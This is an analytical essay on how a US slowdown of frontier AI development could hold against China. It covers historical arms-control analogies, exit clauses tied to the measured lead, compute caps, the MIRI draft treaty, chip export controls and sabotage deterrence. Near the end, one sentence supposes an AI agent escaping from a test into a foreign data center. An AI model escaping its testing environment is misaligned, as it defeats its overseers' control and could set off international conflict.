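The treaty probably lasted as long as it did because neither side gave up or risked much by keeping it. The submarines were old, each side could count most of the other's launchers by satellite, and either could build more if the other did. Reagan's condition resembles the clauses in which AI companies promise to be as careful as their competitors, and it had the same weakness, because the government that judged whether its rival was complying also wanted to be free of the limit.

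Restraint can survive a failed ratification, which is encouraging for AI. If Congress rejected a cap on training compute, the United States and China could still comply with it while monitoring each other. They would have less time to react, however, because a developer can restart idle chips almost at once, while replacing a scrapped submarine takes years.

The ratification premium is also riskier in AI. Nunn's extra defense money left the missile ceilings intact, but a senator who asked for more government data centers in exchange for supporting an AI cap would be asking for more of what the cap was meant to limit. More people would also need concessions, because many interest groups lobby on AI, while Kreps and colleagues note that few lobby on arms control. But their argument also implies that a president known for toughness on China could win approval with fewer concessions than a successor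 whom senators suspected of softness.

### What made the difference?

| Case | What could the restricted industry do instead? | Was cheating visible? | Penalty for outsiders | Who gained at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Sell more expensive substitutes | Mostly, through production and trade | Trade ban | The largest producers | Still in force |
| Test moratorium | Prepare for the next tests | In the atmosphere, yes; underground, not reliably | None | No one in the weapons industry | 34 months |
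| 1963 treaty | Test underground | Yes | None | The military, through the safeguards | Still in force |
| SALT II | Build weapons outside the limits | Mostly | None | The military, through Carter's budget | Observed for about seven years |
| An AI slowdown | Sell existing models, do safety research | Large data centers, yes; what they compute, no | Chip controls, which already apply | Undecided | |

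The moratorium and the 1963 treaty are the most useful cases to compare because they involved the same three governments and the same weapons, less than two years apart. In between, negotiators stopped trying to ban the tests they couldn't agree how to check, and Kennedy made concessions to his generals in return for their consent. Those changes don't fully explain the treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both sides into wanting an agreement.

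SALT II was no more legally binding than the moratorium, but it lasted more than twice as long. It set a ceiling, so weapons makers still had work to do, while the moratorium was a complete stop, which gave the laboratories a strong reason to lobby for its end. This favors slowing AI development over pausing it, and suggests that a slowdown would last longer if companies could keep selling their existing models.

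Any of these arrangements would have less time if applied to AI. SALT II took more than four years to go from outline to signature, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in November, they would grow about 700-fold over a period as long as the moratorium.

None of the four arrangements closely matches a domestic deal that leaves China free to race. The American aerosol limits come nearest in form, since one country held back and its rivals took the business. The limits survived a heavy commercial loss, but nobody thought losing the spray-can market would endanger the country. In March 1958 the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped nuclear testing, which both governments considered vital to their security, but it was testing again by the autumn. It may not have given up on restraint,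 since by then all three powers were rushing to finish their tests before the joint moratorium began.

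## What terms could make a slowdown at home hold while a rival abroad keeps building?

Companies and legislators can accept a slowdown more easily if they know in advance what would end it. If China is not part of the deal, the terms have to specify how much of their lead Americans will give up before they speed up again. A deal that includes China also has to give Beijing reasons to join and not to cheat.

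### Spending only part of the lead

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would start with American rules and no treaty. They put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimate that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. If China were about to become dominant, American companies would speed up again.

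*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a six-month lead can last more than six months after the leader stops. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up, until it advances only through its own research. With constant speeds, a six-month lead lasts six months if the follower learns nothing from the leader, a little over eight if half of its progress comes from diffusion, and 12 if 80 percent does.

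The earlier formula gives the leader more time because it assumes that an imitator slows down as soon as the leader does. If a rival owed 60 percent of its progress to imitation, it would need 15 months to close a six-month gap by that formula and about nine by Gan's. The two estimates of a year don't confirm each other, because Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and worked back to the diffusion it implies.

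In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that a cap then limit the share that goes to capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64 percent to 19 percent and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to build something more durable.

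This plan needs nothing from Beijing. At home, it needs either a law or both an antitrust exemption and willing companies. Those companies could at least sell more of what they already have. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the US lead is large enough that Congress and the executive branch might soon act "deal with China or not". If no scheme is ready, he expects them to do something blunt, like shutting down a lab or two. He also warns that companies could easily game limits on computing power, and he would add safety tests and speed limits.

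A slowdown at the wrong time could increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, which uses the high end of his range of risks, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. That falls to 41 percent if American companies spend 5 percent of their computing power on capabilities and 25 percent on safety, but rises to 97 percent under a ceiling on monthly risk and to 87 percent under a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up with dangerous models of its own.

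Lifland and colleagues propose versions of both rules. They think extra time is worth most near the end, because stronger models can help with safety research. They would loosen the risk ceiling if China sped up, so their ceiling might do better than the one in Gan's model, but only if someone notices the speed-up in time.

### An exit clause, worked through

The simplest way to limit the downside of a deal is to give it an expiry date. As Finke points out, everyone can tell when the date has arrived, including lobbyists who want to influence the decision on renewal. Unlike a clause tied to the measured lead over China, a fixed date also doesn't adjust to what China does in the meantime.

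Suppose American companies have a seven-month lead, Epoch AI's average, and agree to run at half speed while the rival runs at full speed. Congress insists that the lead never fall below three months. A clause that lifts the limit only when the lead reaches three months would take effect too late. If testers need two months to measure the lead and publish the result, and companies need two more to return to full speed, the lead shrinks by another two months, to one.

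The clause therefore has to take effect when the lead falls to five months. That happens after four months, and the companies are back at full speed after eight, with a lead of three months. By then, safety researchers have gained four months.

The testers may also be wrong. If their estimate can be off by a month either way, the clause has to take effect when they measure a lead of six months, because the true lead might be five. But the true lead might also still be seven, in which case the companies can leave on the first day.

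| Speed under the deal | Testers' error | Clause takes effect at a measured lead of | Deal lasts | Safety researchers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 5 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 0.5 | Up to a month either way | 6 months | 4 to 8 months | 2 to 4 months |
| 0.8 | None | 3.8 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| 0.8 | Up to a month either way | 4.8 months | 10 to 20 months | 2 to 4 months |

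As before, a milder slowdown gives safety researchers no extra time, but it does give diplomats longer to work. At a speed of 0.8, a one-month error can't trigger the clause before month six.

A measured clause also adjusts to facts that nobody knows when the deal is signed. If 60 percent of the rival's progress comes from imitation, by the earlier formula it slows to 0.7 of its full speed when the Americans drop to half speed. If the testers are accurate, the five-month clause takes effect after ten months. The deal lasts 14 months and safety researchers gain seven, compared with four under a fixed eight-month expiry. To help predict this, mtslive suggests measuring the share of each foreign release that derives from the public abilities of American models.

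A single published figure for the American lead should determine when all companies are released from the slowdown, so that the most pessimistic company cannot leave first. A company that wanted out could still hold back its best model to make the lead look smaller. Evaluators inside American companies could catch that, but there are none inside Chinese companies, so a secret Chinese model would not trigger the release. The only protection against this is to release companies while the measured lead is still larger, and each month added to that margin leaves one month less for safety research.

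At home, the clause gives hawkish senators a written limit on the slowdown and gives each company some assurance about the others. It also shows Beijing exactly what would make American companies start racing again, which gives Chinese developers a reason to hold back or to hide their progress.

### What Beijing might accept

Leicht and Singer describe how a domestic deal could lead to an international one. Companies would agree on what pacing means and how to check it. The government would then remove legal barriers, write the standard into law so that no company could defect, and eventually pursue it internationally. Singer thinks Beijing's refusal in September probably reflected geopolitics and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. However, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, written before a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, rates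 China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low.

China may object less to restraint itself than to staying behind the United States. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. alesziegler, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks neither country would accept second place, so the only deal they could make is a ceiling that is the same for both. A Townhall columnist recalls in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that he cited the slow growth of American–Soviet nuclear cooperation to a counterpart in Beijing, who answered that things had ended badly for the Soviets.

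Equal terms are the hardest to enforce, however. In Gan's agreement game, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, but both keep adding chips, so a secret program runs faster the later it starts. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to match the leader's paused models. If it starts after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time.

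With Gan's payoffs, a one-in-three chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it from cheating at the start, because a cheat who is caught loses the benefits of the deal and gets an ordinary race. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the same chance takes more inspection, until, after about 19 months in the example, inspection costs more than the deal is worth. If inspection cost half as much, the deal could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the deal could never start.

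If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the original cost. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates mean little. The direction of the effect matters more, because a concession that makes a deal fairer to China, such as more chips, also gives Americans less time to react if China breaks it.

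### Threatening trade

To address the problem of rank, Salib argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to sharply restrict trade until both countries pace AI development. Unlike the present chip controls, restrictions that ended once both sides did so would punish only a refusal to pace, as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did.

Suppose Beijing values continuing to race at 4 and pacing in second place at 2.5. If trade limits lower the value of racing to 3, Beijing will still race. If they lower it to 2, Beijing will agree to pace. If the deal also offered China a way out of second place, raising the value of pacing to 3.5, the milder limits would be enough. Washington can therefore threaten milder limits if it offers China better terms.

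The threat also has to be believable. If Americans would lose 1.5 from the limits and gain only 1 from a Chinese slowdown, Beijing can expect Washington to back down. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost of a sharp decoupling from China at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. Throttling would cost less than that, but the losses would fall on exporters, farmers and importers, who are well organized in Congress.

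China has also shown that it can retaliate. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a contributor describes an administration that was trying to secure Chinese minerals and magnets and to end a Chinese boycott of American soybeans, while its 90-day tariff pause was losing credibility as leverage. Salib could answer that an effective threat never has to be carried out, and the Montreal Protocol's never was. But most of the world supported that threat, and the United States would probably be making this one alone.

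### A treaty led by both powers

The most detailed draft of a joint halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council.

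The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed could pass the lower limit in about a week but would need roughly two years to reach the upper one. A hidden cluster of that size could break the rules but could not train a model close to the frontier.

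Limits on training aren't enough by themselves, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After three years, a run at the limit could match one that takes 27 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research that advances toward superintelligence. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services, which is plausible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

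The draft requires a lot from both countries. Scher and colleagues concede that it gives up the American lead and forgoes useful AI, and that it could expose sensitive information to inspectors. If it were a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. The council could change the thresholds to keep up with the technology, but that means senators would be voting on limits that the two governments might later rewrite.

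Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They would start with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions as concern grows. They also argue against waiting, since more chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities. These risks make early steps worthwhile, but they don't show that the later restrictions would follow.

Their halt might last decades. Finke prefers a fixed term of five years, during which a new organization would write the conditions for loosening the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the deal by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center, so members would have time to react if an outsider acquired the chips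 for a large training run. If no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out. The notice period would not protect members against one that cheats in secret.

### Export controls: a lever and an obstacle

Chip export controls protect the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind China. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. If so, chips are the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing. But supplying them would shorten the lead, and refusing to would give Beijing a reason to reject a deal.

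Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the offer could shorten an agreement. If the follower's own research ran at 27 percent of the leader's pace instead of 13, with the same six-month lag, it could catch a leader that had stopped advancing in about nine months instead of 12, and the example agreement would last eight months instead of 19. But the model suggests that chips are not the main source of the lead. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds a month and a half to the 12 months it needs to catch up, while halving diffusion adds almost three months. Washington might therefore trade some chips for a Chinese slowdown if it could also stop distillation and the theft of algorithms.

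AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a middle way, in which the United States would let companies export only chips no better than those China makes itself. The American advantage in computing power would then stay fixed instead of growing. But the quantity of chips also matters, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200s.

Waiting also weakens the leverage Washington gets from chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the controls imposed in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive to make its own chips. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the drive long predates the controls, so lifting them would not end it. Either way, American chips will be worth less to Beijing once Chinese factories can replace them, which is a reason to trade them sooner, provided that Washington gets something in return.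 According to the Carnegie Endowment, Trump did not seem to have received anything in return when he decided in late 2025 to let China buy more advanced chips.

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between trading the controls away and enforcing them robustly, but called a middle path more likely. That could be the worst outcome for a slowdown, because leaky controls would do less to protect the lead and Beijing would still resent them.

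### Sabotage in place of trust

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, do not expect a voluntary halt to work, because militaries want the dangerous abilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would assume the other was cheating. They think states are already restrained by what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

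*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible attacks on a rival's AI projects, from spying to covert damage to training runs, open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, missile strikes on data centers, and finally wider conflict. Building data centers underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, so states can't easily escape the threat. The paper recommends that states agree on the ladder in advance and build data centers far from cities. The threat would also give each state leverage to demand inspections, which would identify the data centers that only serve customers.

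The appeal in a two-level game is that nobody has to ratify anything. But the companies that own the data centers, and the towns near them, would become part of a military standoff without agreeing to it.

Gan's model suggests when such a threat might be useful. An exit clause deters cheating only if the other side believes that Americans would start racing again. When the risks are as high as in the main scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race that will probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to race therefore isn't credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Sabotage would let a government stop a cheater without racing.

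However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could lead to nuclear escalation and would probably be temporary, because progress in hardware and algorithms will continue. It adds that a race also raises the risk of escalation, and doesn't try to settle which is worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. An unequal standoff would tempt the stronger side to attack.

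Accidents add another danger, because an American agent that escaped from a test into a Chinese data center would look much like covert sabotage.

### Home first or treaty first?

Scher and colleagues, in the MIRI draft, and Lifland and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, think one country can gain only a little time alone. The first group estimates six months and the second about a year. Both think an agreement between states could gain far more, but they differ on what to do first.

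| | Home first | Treaty first |
|---|---|---|
| Time it could gain | Up to about a year | Years, possibly decades |
| Whose consent it needs | American companies, and the president or Congress | All of these, plus Beijing and those who must carry out its orders |
| What must be true of the lead | It is large, and someone can measure it | China accepts its rank under the deal |
| What must be true of China | It follows suit, or catches up slowly enough for Americans to react | It fears a disaster enough to accept checks |
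| What can go wrong | The year ends with nothing to replace the deal | The talks take longer than the time left |

Starting at home is easier because the United States can do it without another country's agreement. Lifland and colleagues add that regulators would learn how to run a slowdown, and that China might follow because it also wants AI to develop safely. The risk is that the United States gives up part of its lead and gets nothing in return. A treaty avoids that by binding both sides from the start, but it could take years to negotiate, as SALT II did. Lifland and colleagues also warn that a treaty could leave much computing power idle, which might produce a very fast takeoff if the treaty collapsed.

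Governments can prepare for a treaty while they argue about a domestic deal. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) made a similar case before the September summit. Such talks commit neither side to slowing down, so they need little consent at home.

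An American law could also combine the two sequences. It could slow companies for a year, with an exit clause like the one above, and lapse unless China accepted comparable limits by then. Congress would be voting for only a short commitment, and Washington could still offer Beijing a renewal. But if Chinese leaders cared more about catching up than about the danger, they would let the year run out, and the American lead would be a few months shorter.
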